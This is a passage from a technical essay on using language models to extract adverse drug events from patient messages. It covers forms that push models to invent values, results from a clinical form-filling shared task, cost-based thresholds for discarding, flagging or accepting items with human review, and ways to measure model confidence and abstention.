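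Merging "no" with "not documented" makes the results look far more consistent, but it loses the difference between a note that denies an item and one that doesn't mention it. For the full-size GPT-5.4, on 1,500 of the notes, merging raised the median agreement between wordings from 0.68 to 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is probably better to accept "no" only when the model can quote the words that deny the item, and to record anything else as "not stated" or "cannot tell".

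The remaining 29.4% of disagreements, roughly 7,200 cases, should worry a safety team more because one wording led the model to find an item and another led it to find nothing. Murin had no human labels, so the study can't show which answer was right, but some of the empty answers are presumably omissions that a different prompt would have avoided.

Prompts can also merge the categories by design. In *eCREAM-MedCorpus*, Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues (2026) told models to answer "unknown" if a value "is not mentioned or you are not sure", so "unknown" can mean either that the text omits the value or that the model is unsure of it. An earlier dataset, in *Converting Annotated Clinical Cases into Structured Case Report Forms* (2025), at least separates "no" from "not available" and counts a "no" in the patient's history as information.

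A blank field still doesn't show whether the text lacks the information or the model missed it. In one project in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, a model returned answers for passages containing no evidence, and the team fixed this by telling it to output nothing in such cases. This reduces invented answers but leaves more blanks.

Two 2026 benchmarks, both named ExtractBench, treat missing fields differently. The February *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes a value, an explicit null and a field missing from the output, and it counts omissions and inventions separately. The July *ExtractBench* (2026) scores a missing field the same as an explicit null, so a model can earn full marks for skipping an empty field. For drug safety, every checklist field should have an explicit value, so that a blank always indicates an error.

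### Forms that leave no room for doubt

A good model can still produce a bad record if the form doesn't allow a good one. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this by asking thirteen models questions that their input couldn't answer, changing only the format of the answer. In one case, the models had to say how people had reacted to a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies.

When GPT-5.5 answered in ordinary prose, it invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials. When the form required it to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, it invented one in all 40. When the list included "insufficient evidence", it never did. The nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials with that option available.

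Instructions were a weak substitute, since telling models not to infer sentiment made no difference to four of the six that Usman tested with the required form. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nothing when given that form, but it broke the format by replying in prose every time. Software that expects a completed form might reject such a reply, and if nobody checks the rejected replies, the company loses the whole message.

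The type of field mattered too. In a second test, about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 had to pick the customer's mood from a list and invented one in all 20 trials. It invented no quotations, because the quotation field was free text and it could write "no quote available". When Usman supplied the transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't simply refusing difficult forms.

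None of these inputs were medical, and they contained no evidence, whereas Mum's message contains conflicting evidence. Some evidence for "fainted" may make a model even more likely to choose it, though *PhantomFill* doesn't test that.

Some prompts instruct models to invent values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells models in its prompt that if they can't extract a required field and the form has no default, they should use the first permitted value. If the permitted values were "fainting" and "seizure", in that order, a model that couldn't tell which had occurred would record "fainting".

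Forms can lose information even when people fill them in. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a note describes a patient as "alert, at times confused". The form's field for level of consciousness has four values, and the clinician chose "alert". None of the other completed fields mentions the confusion.

Checking the output's format won't catch these errors. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced correctly formatted output 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its responses were right in every field.

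### The 2026 form-filling task

*Fill the Case Report Forms for patients with Dyspnea* (2025), from the CL4Health workshop on patient-oriented language processing, is the largest recent comparison of systems on a clinical form. It invited teams to complete a research form about patients with dyspnoea (breathlessness), using Italian emergency department notes or their English translations. The form has 134 items, all of which allow the answer "unknown". Seven items about long-term illness also allow "possibly", but 61 items allow only "yes", "no" or "unknown".

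Nearly every field is empty for any given note, so accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the 10,000 messages. In the larger collection that Labruna and colleagues built from the same hospital's notes, answering "unknown" every time is more accurate (97.8%) than their best system (97.1%). The organisers therefore ranked entries by macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

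*sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (Sommer, Till and Matthes, 2026) describes a system based on MedGemma-27B, a medical model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The system first prompts the model to decide whether the note contains information about an item. If not, the system records "unknown" and stops. If so, it prompts the model for the value. Both prompts include ten worked examples.

The team also tested the system without the examples, without the first question, and without either. They report true positives, false positives and false negatives as percentages that add up to 100 in each row. If these are shares of all the correct fills, false fills and misses, precision and recall follow from them:

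| Version | Macro-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.330 | 7% | 96% |
| First question only | 0.423 | 28% | 77% |
| Examples only | 0.572 | 44% | 81% |
| Both | 0.604 | 48% | 73% |

The basic version filled in far too much by Sommer and colleagues' own figures, with false fills making up 92.35% of its total and misses only 0.30%. They nevertheless call it "overly conservative" and write that it missed most positive cases. Kaczmarek and colleagues' pilot model wrongly filled 5.96% of all fields and correctly filled 1.57%, yet they also describe it as cautious.

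Most of the gain in macro-F1 came from the examples. Adding the first question to them raised precision by about three points and lowered recall by about seven. That improved the competition score, but it's a poor trade if a missed event does more harm than a false alarm. The figures may also overstate how much the examples helped. The team drew both the examples and the development data from the official training set, which had only ten notes, and they don't explain how they kept the two apart. On the hidden test set, the full system scored 0.55, against 0.68 for the winner.

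Sommer and colleagues say that distinguishing a ruled-out condition from missing information is a known difficulty, and their first question may add to it. They ask the model whether information about the item is present, and define the answers as "present" and "absent". If a note rules out lung disease, the information is present but the disease is absent. If the model answers "no", the ruled-out condition ends up as "unknown". They also tell the model to pay attention to unclear mentions but don't say how to answer for them, so a "possibly" may never reach the later question that would allow it.

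*LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) used a different method and scored 0.63. A language model first summarises the note under nine headings, and fixed rules then turn the summary into the form. On the 80 English development notes, the system found 236 values, missed 128 and added 170 false ones. The summaries left out some items, such as agitation, which the rules could not restore. However, the rules cut false fills on four troublesome items from 46 to 14.

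Both systems filter early, so later steps can't recover what the first step drops. If omissions are the worse mistake, the first step should collect every candidate passage, including the denied and doubtful ones, and later steps should assign each a status without deleting any. Telling the model to be more cautious is unlikely to achieve this. Labruna and colleagues added the instruction "Be very cautious!" and told the model to assume "unknown" unless the note explicitly mentioned an item. Macro-F1 rose by 0.009 when the model handled one item at a time and barely changed otherwise. In a drug safety inbox, that kind of instruction would encourage the model to leave out the possible fit.

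## Turning the costs of errors into decision thresholds

A system that keeps every doubtful passage must still accept each one, discard it or flag it for a person. To choose the option with the lowest expected cost, it needs the probability that the passage is relevant and the cost of each kind of mistake.

The probability here is the chance that a careful reader would count the passage as something to capture. For the message about Mum, it should be close to 100% even if a seizure is unlikely. Another invented message is harder to judge: "Is it safe to drive on Drug A after a funny turn?" The sender may have had a funny turn, or may only be asking. Suppose the model gives the message a 10% chance of describing a real event.

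### Deciding without a reviewer

Let M be the cost of missing a real event and A the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the system discards an item whose probability is p, it pays M whenever the item turns out to be real, so the expected cost is p × M. If it accepts the item, it pays A whenever the item isn't real, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Accepting is cheaper when

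p > A / (A + M)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a slightly more general form of this rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs. Doctors had an earlier version called the "treatment threshold", the probability of illness at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* credits it to Pauker and Kassirer.

Suppose a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 2. The threshold is then 2/102, or about 0.0196, and the probability for the message about the funny turn is well above that. Accepting the message has an expected cost of 1.8, compared with 10 for discarding it, so the system should accept it even though it is probably not a report of anything. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

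The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a missed seizure. Any threshold therefore implies a ratio. In an example about hospice referral, *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* equates a 10% threshold with the view that missing a needed referral is nine times worse than making an unnecessary one. By the same arithmetic, a system that drops everything under 50% implicitly treats a missed seizure and a false alarm as equally bad.

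Elkan warns that it is easy to assign contradictory costs. A well-known loan dataset assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, even though refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash in both cases. Whoever wrote the table had counted lost profit as a cost in one cell and measured the other cells from a different baseline. In drug safety, the most likely version of this mistake is to include the reviewer's time in the cost of a false alarm and then count it again as a separate review cost.

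### Adding a person who can check

Now let the system flag an item for review at cost R, and assume for the moment that reviewers are always right. A review costs R whatever the probability, so there are three expected costs to compare. With R set at 1, they look like this:

| Action | Expected cost | Cost for the funny-turn message | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | p × M | 10 | p is below R/M, here 0.01 |
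| Flag | R | 1 | p is between the two thresholds |
| Accept | (1 − p) × A | 1.8 | p is above 1 − R/A, here 0.5 |

The idea goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises Chow's cost model as a rule to abstain when the expected cost of deciding is higher than the cost of abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives both kinds of error the same cost, so the range of probabilities where the model abstains is symmetrical. If abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, the model abstains between 20% and 80%. Unequal error costs make the range asymmetrical, and in the invented case it runs from 1% to 50%.

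The upper threshold doesn't depend on the cost of a miss. Accepting an item and reviewing it both capture a real event, so the choice between them depends only on whether a review costs less than the false alarms it would prevent. Reviewing therefore never makes sense if a false alarm costs less than a review.

The middle band disappears when the cost of a review, R, reaches A × M / (A + M), which is 1.96 here. Both thresholds then equal 0.0196, the threshold for a system with no reviewer. Above that value of R, the system should go back to accepting or discarding each item without review.

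All of this assumes the probabilities are accurate, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when they contain errors.

An item that passes the upper threshold may still need a flag. For example, the message about Mum clearly describes an event, but someone has to ask what happened.

### The costs for 10,000 messages

Apply the two thresholds to the monthly inbox, in which 200 of the 10,000 messages describe a real event. The invented model sorts them like this:

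| Band | Messages | Real events | Share real | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded, below 0.01 | 8,500 | 9 | 0.1% | 9 misses × 100 = 900 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 81 | 6% | 1,350 reviews × 1 = 1,350 |
| Accepted, above 0.5 | 150 | 110 | 73% | 40 false alarms × 2 = 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 2,330 |

The company could use the same model in other ways. The F1 column scores the final records, after any review.

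| Policy | Omissions | False alarms | Reviews | Total cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the flagged messages | 9 | 40 | 1,350 | 2,330 | 0.89 |
| Accept them unread | 9 | 1,309 | 0 | 3,518 | 0.22 |
| Drop them | 90 | 40 | 0 | 9,080 | 0.63 |
| Review all 10,000 messages | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

Dropping the doubtful messages costs almost as much as having people read the entire inbox, because the 81 lost events cost 8,100, which is nearly as much as the company saves on reading.

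Accepting the flagged messages unread costs much less than dropping them but about 50% more than reviewing them. A company without reviewers could bring the cost slightly below 3,518 by raising the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.0196. If the probabilities are right, it couldn't get below 2,330 that way, because review is the cheapest option for every message in the band.

These costs are in units of one review. If a review takes five minutes, reviewing the flagged messages takes about 112 hours a month, and a miss cost of 100 means the company would spend a little over eight hours reading to avoid one omission.

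The figure of 100 is open to question, but the conclusion holds across a wide range of values. With the messages sorted as above, reviewing the middle band is better than dropping it as long as one miss outweighs about 17 reviews (1,350 reviews for 81 events). Reading the discard pile as well is worthwhile only if one miss outweighs about 944 reviews (8,500 reviews for 9 events). A team that can't agree on whether the right number is 50 or 500 can still agree to review the middle band.

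The cost of a false alarm matters more when choosing between reviewing and accepting. Reviewing prevents 1,269 false alarms at a cost equal to 1,350 reviews, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs more than about 1.06 times as much as a review.

Assuming that reviewers are perfect is optimistic. In an experiment reported in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), hiding some of a model's predictions from clinicians changed the balance between their false positives and false negatives.

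### Why F1 hides the choice

F1 equals twice the number of correct captures, divided by the sum of that doubled count, the false alarms, and the omissions. One more omission therefore adds as much to the denominator as one more false alarm.

Without reviewers, the company would have to either accept or drop the flagged messages. Dropping them gives a much higher F1 (0.63 compared with 0.22) but costs 5,562 more, because it loses 81 real events to avoid 1,269 cheap false alarms.

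F1 also leaves out the reviewers' time, so reviewing everything gets a perfect score even though it is the most expensive policy in the table. Weighted versions of F1 that count recall more heavily than precision help with the first problem, but the weight is itself a cost ratio, and these versions still leave out the reviewers' time. A team should ask for the counts of omissions, false alarms and flagged items, and apply its own costs to them.

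### A test on hospital records

In their 2022 preprint *Selective prediction for extracting unstructured clinical data*, Swaminathan, Lopez and colleagues applied two cost-based thresholds to real clinical text. Their models used pathology reports from Stanford Hospital to answer four yes-or-no questions. One was whether the patient had a confirmed glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The other three were whether the patient had surgery for rectal cancer and, for each of two particular operations, whether the surgery was of that type. The models were simple by current standards, a form of logistic regression based on how often words and short phrases appeared.

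To set the costs, the researchers surveyed the clinicians and chart reviewers who would use the data. They asked each person to imagine an imperfect model sorting 100 charts for a research dataset, and to say how many charts they would read by hand to prevent one mistake. Seven people answered. After removing one outlier, the average was 13.5 charts to prevent a false positive and 8 to prevent a false negative. Each abstention requires one manual review, so the cost ratio of false positive to false negative to abstention was 13.5 : 8 : 1.

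They then searched for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost and compared it with the best single threshold. People read the charts that scored between the two thresholds.

| Question | Test charts | Model abstained | Recall, one threshold | Recall, two thresholds | Precision, one threshold | Precision, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 264 | 43% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
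| Rectal cancer surgery | 240 | 9% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Abdominoperineal resection | 394 | 5% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Low anterior resection | 353 | 10% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The scores for two thresholds cover only the charts that the model decided, so part of the improvement comes from excluding hard charts. That is fair if people then read the excluded charts. For low anterior resection, the model abstained on 32% of the charts that recorded the operation, but on only 4.9% of the others. For abdominoperineal resection, the figures were 25% and 2.3%. If the team had treated an abstention as a "no", it would have lost between a quarter and a third of the real cases, and the low overall abstention rate of 5% or 10% would not have revealed the loss.

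For glioblastoma, using two thresholds instead of one cut the total cost from 350 to 173. False positives fell from 20 to 2 and false negatives from 10 to 4, in exchange for 114 manual reviews. The preprint reports smaller savings of 16%, 35% and 41% for the other three questions, but those figures match the error counts only if a false positive costs 8 and a false negative costs 4, rather than the 13.5 and 8 from the survey. With the survey's costs, the same error counts give savings of about 25%, 47% and 58%, so the discrepancy doesn't weaken the case for two thresholds.

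During development, the researchers also reread the charts where the model and the human label disagreed, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. This is sensible, but it can't find cases where the model and the human labeler made the same error.

With the glioblastoma costs of 13.5, 8 and 1, the formulas give thresholds of 0.125, below which the model should discard, and 0.926, above which it should accept. The search produced 0.27 and 0.90. Its lower threshold is more than twice the formula's value, perhaps because the probabilities were inaccurate or there were too few charts to locate the threshold precisely.

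The journal version, *Selective prediction for extracting unstructured clinical data* (2023), adds depression as a fifth variable, tests two more types of model and varies the costs. The depression models abstained on between 0% and 97% of notes. Total cost ranged from 58% lower to 9% higher than that of a model that couldn't abstain. In theory, having the option to abstain can't raise the cost of the best decision, so the increase probably means that some thresholds didn't generalize to new notes.

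These respondents considered a false positive worse than a false negative, whereas in drug safety a false negative is worse. Their answer makes sense for a research dataset, where including a patient without glioblastoma distorts the results and missing a patient who has it only makes the sample a little smaller. But a drug safety system that used their ratio would discard the funny-turn message, because 10% is below their lower threshold of 12.5%. How harmful each error is depends on how the data is used, so a team that uses the same model for a second purpose needs to reassess it.

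### Finding out what a miss costs

The answer to the survey's question converts directly into a threshold, so the person answering doesn't have to think about probabilities. If someone would read 100 messages to prevent one omission, then M is 100 reviews and the discard threshold is one in 100.

The method comes from Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*. People routinely depart from standard decision theory, which assumes that they weigh outcomes by their probability. Tsalatsanis and colleagues therefore ask people how much they would regret each mistake. They see this as a way to draw on both intuition and deliberate reasoning.

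Even so, six people in the Stanford survey gave quite different answers. Their answers for a false negative ranged from 3 to 15 charts, which would put the discard threshold between 33% and about 7%. Their answers for a false positive ranged from 10 to 20, which moves the upper threshold only from 90% to 95%. Disagreement about false negatives therefore has a much larger effect on what the system discards, and an average can hide it. The one outlier the researchers removed may also have been a considered opinion, although they did follow up with respondents about their reasons.

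The answer also depends on whom the team asks. Reviewers deal with the extra work every day and may never see the harm from a missed report. Safety physicians and patients would probably give higher numbers. A drug company should at least ask both groups, using concrete cases. "How many messages would you read to find one missed seizure in someone taking a drug with no known link to seizures?" is easier to answer than a question about misses in general.

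An estimate of the harm from an omission should include legal consequences as well as medical ones. Reporting rules set deadlines, so a report missed because it would have cost too much to find is still late.

Some methods don't require error costs to be specified. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes one limit on the share of real cases that a model may abstain on, and another for the rest. The method then chooses the two thresholds that best separate the classes within those limits. This is useful when the number of reviewers is fixed. But somebody still has to choose the limits, and a tight limit forces the model to decide cases that a person should review.

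### Costs that vary with the event

So far M has been 100 for every omission, but a missed seizure clearly does more harm than a missed itch, and the formulas allow M to differ between items. In Elkan's card-payment example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. With those numbers, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

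*Cost sensitive hierarchical document classification to triage PubMed abstracts for manual curation* describes a similar scheme for an immunology database. Its classifier sorts abstracts into seven topics, and nobody reads the ones in low-priority topics. The penalty is 0.2 for confusing two low-priority topics and 1 for confusing two high-priority ones. The scheme is mainly meant to keep high-priority abstracts out of low-priority topics, where they would be lost.

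For drug safety, the natural divisions are the ones that already determine reporting deadlines, namely whether an event is serious and whether the product information lists it. Here is one invented set of costs, with a review still at 1 and a false alarm at 2:

| Possible event | Cost of a miss | Discard below |
|---|---|---|
| Not serious, listed | 20 | 5% |
| Not serious, unlisted | 50 | 2% |
| Serious, listed | 200 | 0.5% |
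| Serious, unlisted | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A message with a 3% chance of reporting a listed headache is discarded, while one with the same chance of reporting an unlisted seizure goes to a person. The upper threshold is 50% in every row. A company may want to review all serious events anyway, because a person has to assess them before the deadline.

This only works if the system judges seriousness cautiously. A model that reads "funny turn" as dizziness would apply the 5% threshold to something that might have been a seizure. The system should use the most serious reading the words allow, which is another reason to store competing readings. The lowest thresholds also require the model to distinguish a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.5%, and few models have been tested on enough rare events to show that they can.

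### Rare and catastrophic misses

Some omissions would do far more harm than any of these numbers reflect. The standard example is thalidomide. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which develops guidance on drug safety, traces the modern system of sharing case reports to that disaster. According to the report, the disaster exposed severe deficiencies in how countries monitored medicines.

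If we treat a miss like that as infinitely bad, M is infinite and R/M is zero, so the system has to send a person every message with any chance of being real. In the invented inbox, that means 10,000 reviews a month. Without reviewers, the system would have to accept everything.

*Improving sensitivity of machine learning methods for automated case identification* trained four types of classifier to find liver and bile-duct cases in medical records, raising the cost of a miss from 1 to 1,000. Going from 1 to 10 helped two of them. A decision tree went from finding 89% of the cases to 92%, while the share of irrelevant records it cleared fell from 71% to 69%. Another classifier went from 90% to 95% of the cases, but the share of irrelevant records it cleared fell from 68% to 54%. Between 25 and 200, almost nothing changed. At 400, three of the four began to flag nearly everything, and at 800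 they flagged every record. The fourth, a support vector machine, hardly responded to the cost and still missed 13% of cases at 1,000. Raising the cost of a miss during training therefore brought modest gains at best. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then applying the costs to the probabilities, where their effect is easier to see.

A company that discards anything has given a miss a finite weight, even if nobody has written it down. It is better to choose a high weight openly and to treat catastrophic cases separately.

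Kjoersvik and Bate (2022), who work for the drug makers MSD and GSK, discuss such cases in an opinion article, *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*. They define a black swan event as an unexpected link between a medicine and a harm that changes how people use the medicine and looks predictable afterwards. They argue that many such events surprise doctors but are not difficult for software to capture. For example, cisapride, a stomach drug, turned out to disturb the heart's rhythm. Few people thought that plausible, but the reports described a familiar problem in familiar terms, so an extraction model could have captured it.

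The heart drug practolol is a more worrying case. It caused a new syndrome that included scarring of the lining of the abdomen, and the early reports were vague because nobody had a name for it. A model trained on older reports would have had few similar examples to learn from and might have given these reports low probabilities.

The formulas can fail badly when messages are related, because they treat each one separately. Suppose twenty messages describe the same odd symptom, and the model gives each a 0.5% chance of being a real event. With a miss cost of 100, discarding one message has an expected cost of 0.5, which is less than the review cost of 1, so the system discards all twenty. But the messages are probably either all real or all irrelevant. If they are real, the company has lost a new safety signal, which might cost 50,000 rather than 20 × 100. The expected cost of discarding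 the group is then 0.5% of 50,000, or 250. Reading all twenty would cost only 20, and reading two or three would probably be enough.

The remedy is to send some messages to a person regardless of the probability the model assigns them. Kjoersvik and Bate recommend that a model always be able to return "requires human review" or state that it can't make a prediction. They also recommend triggers that send more work to people when the incoming data change, and a second detection method as independent of the first as possible. For the inbox, that could mean flagging any message whose wording is unlike the training data, and any cluster of similar messages about one drug. Neither rule would have helped with silicone breast implants, another of their examples, because reports of suspected harm reached the safety systems late or not at all.

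## Measuring the model's confidence

To use the thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5, the team needs the probability that a careful reader would count a passage as relevant. Most available signals measure how strongly the model favours the answer it has just given, which is slightly different.

Sometimes the conversion is easy. If a model answers "no event" with 99% confidence, the chance of an event is 1%, exactly the discard threshold. Software that uses only the 99% figure would treat this as one of the model's safest decisions.

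### Token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some services return those probabilities along with the text. Suppose the model gives 62% to "possible", 30% to "present" and 8% to "absent" for the assertion status of Mum's episode. The software could measure confidence by the top probability, the 32-point margin between the top two, or the entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. If an answer takes several tokens, the lowest token probability is usually more informative than the average, because many high probabilities can hide a low one in the average.

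In a recent extraction test, this kind of margin predicted errors better than the model's stated confidence did. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, had a model read heart scan reports and grade the narrowing of each coronary artery on a six-point scale. Radiologists graded 1,077 of the arteries from the same text, and the model disagreed with them on 110, nearly always by a single grade. An increase of one standard deviation in doubt, as measured by the margin, went with about 4.2 times the odds of an error. When doubt was measured by the model's stated confidence, the same increase went with only 1.6 times the odds.

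They also used a later, more reliable examination to check whether the margin could help detect errors in the scan report itself, and found that it was almost no help. In a subset of 42 arteries where the two examinations disagreed, the model had correctly extracted the scan report's grade for 38. A high score therefore suggests that the model has read the text correctly, but is little evidence that the text is true.

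High token probabilities can also accompany less accurate output. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), Hakim, Painter and colleagues trained a model to turn Japanese case reports from GSK's safety database into English narratives, which is translation rather than extraction. Drug safety experts reviewed 210 narratives, and those with higher average entropy tended to be more clinically accurate. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model was most confident where it was most likely to be wrong. However, the model was weak, with adverse event errors in 66% of the narratives, and averaging entropy over a whole narrative may have hidden any useful signal.

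Some providers don't reveal these numbers at all, so Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of one comparison in *Knowing When to Abstain*.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model how confident it is is simpler and works with any model. The prompt can include a question such as "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that this passage describes an adverse event?" But the answer is also generated text, and it may not match how often the model is right.

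In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a model recommended which medicines older patients might stop taking. The confidence it assigned to its decisions never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong, so letting it abstain when unsure improved the results only slightly.

Inflated confidence scores can still be useful if they rank cases correctly. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose rare diseases from lists of findings. On the rarest diseases, the models' stated confidence was far too high, but one model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) For other models, the AUC was close to 0.5. A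 team with labelled examples can rescale scores that are too high, but rescaling can't help if the ranking is random.

### Letting the model decide to abstain

Another approach gives the model an explicit option to abstain instead of asking it for a confidence score. Most of the evidence, which comes from exam questions and diagnosis, is discouraging.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to medical multiple-choice questions with the option "I abstain", which they presented as a safety-critical decision. Abstaining was the only sensible choice, but leading models rarely did so, even when the researchers hid the question.

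Machcha and colleagues removed essential details from medical exam questions, and human annotators judged abstaining appropriate in 77.55% of the cases they labelled. The model abstained in only 13.16% of the cases that called for it, and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages fit a set of 49 cases in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained seven times, five of them appropriately. They conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, which seems generous, because about as many abstentions would have been appropriate if the seven cases had been picked at random.

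The same study found that adding an abstention option raised the models' measured uncertainty much more than removing details from the question did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little, and turning on Qwen models' "thinking" mode made them abstain slightly less.

Models now differ widely in this respect. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also deleted the correct answers from multiple-choice questions, and told eleven models that "none" was an acceptable reply. Depending on the model, they answered between 12% and 97.5% of the questions anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every benchmark, but in a related test on medical questions it gave a false answer 54% of the time.

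These results don't transfer directly to extraction. A multiple-choice question pushes a model to pick an answer, whereas an extraction model can often leave an item out. A model that rarely answers "I can't tell" might therefore invent a value for a required field and leave an optional one blank without flagging it.

In drug safety, the company can also respond to "I can't tell" in two ways, by asking the sender or by passing the message to a reviewer. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether models can choose between similar actions in diagnosis. They made 200 test cases from 50 synthetic patients by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence on each. Versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT could each give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 cases, the three models did not all choose the same action. Even with all the evidence,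 Qwen asked for more half the time, while Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases.

Yang and Wu also had Qwen choose only between diagnosing and abstaining. It got 105 diagnoses right and 32 wrong, and abstained on the other 63 cases. With all three actions available, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became correct or went to a clinician, but 43 of the 105 cases it had diagnosed correctly no longer got a correct diagnosis. After asking for a fact, it made a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of cases, compared with 38.1% when it received a random fact instead, a difference that could easily be chance.

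It seems safer to treat a model's "I abstain" as one reason to flag an item, and never to discard an item because the model didn't abstain.

### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

A language model can choose its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may produce different records. If a system runs the prompt ten times and seven of the records include a seizure, it can use 70% as the confidence score for that seizure.

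Different wording complicates the count. Suppose ten runs name last week's event as "seizure" four times, "fainting" three times, "fit" twice and "convulsion" once. The most common label has only 40%, but three of the four labels mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping answers that share a meaning, which here gives 70% for a seizure and 30% for a faint. It then computes the entropy over the groups:

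−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

The figure would be 1.28 without grouping, and zero if all ten answers meant the same thing. Another model usually does the grouping, and it can make mistakes too. If it groups "funny turn" with "fainting", the figure leaves out some real doubt.

The additional runs may not help much. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, compared ways to predict whether a small Qwen model could solve a maths problem. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 on macro-F1, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy over five answers. Extraction may be different, but it would be sensible to try the lowest token probability first because it needs only one run.

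Sampling is also too coarse for a threshold of 0.01. If an event appears in 1% of runs, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and ten runs can't distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.1%.

A more basic problem is that a model can make the same mistake in every run, and the agreement between runs then looks like certainty. Agreement is correct, however, when the text itself expresses doubt and every run records that doubt. If all ten runs return "possible seizure, GP suspected a faint", the entropy is zero because the model has interpreted the message correctly.

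### Ensembles and second models

An ensemble is a group of separately built models that process the same text. Differences between their outputs are more informative than differences between one model's repeated outputs, although models trained on similar text will make some of the same errors.

An ensemble of several models costs more to build and run than a single model, so researchers often imitate one by running a single model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues scored several such methods in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), on a scale where 0 means abstaining at random and 1 is perfect. Three versions of dropout scored 0.48 or 0.49 on predicting deaths from hospital records, at the top of the table. The same three scored between −0.04 and −0.23 on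 assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records, so abstaining at random would have been better. Code assignment is closer to extraction than death prediction is, because several codes can apply to one record and most codes don't.

Disagreement can also be too common to act on. An ensemble of the three models in Yang and Wu's study that deferred whenever they disagreed would have sent clinicians 69% of the cases.

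A second model can instead check the first one's record against the source, but Fox and colleagues, using planted errors, found that this works poorly for omissions. The benchmark *AbsenceBench* (2025), subtitled "Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing", points to the same weakness.

A checker doesn't have to be a language model. One safeguard from Hakim and colleagues uses dictionaries to list the medicines in the source and in the output, and stops the case if a name appears in only one of them. In 20 randomly chosen cases, it caught every medicine the model had invented. The same comparison can also catch a medicine that the output left out.

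The check was much less useful for adverse events. Many event terms had no match even in the human translations, possibly because people describe events in ordinary words, such as "not been right since", that medical dictionaries are unlikely to contain. The check also misses misspelled names.

### An item that was never proposed has no score

Every signal so far applies only to what the model wrote. If the record for Mum's message contains only Drug A and a start date, both entries may score 99%, and the record will look excellent even though the possible fit is missing and therefore has no score.

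Research on confidence can have the same gap. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues could include an artery only if the model had extracted a grade for it, so a skipped artery couldn't be one of the 110 errors. Their results show how well the margin detects wrong values, but not missing ones.

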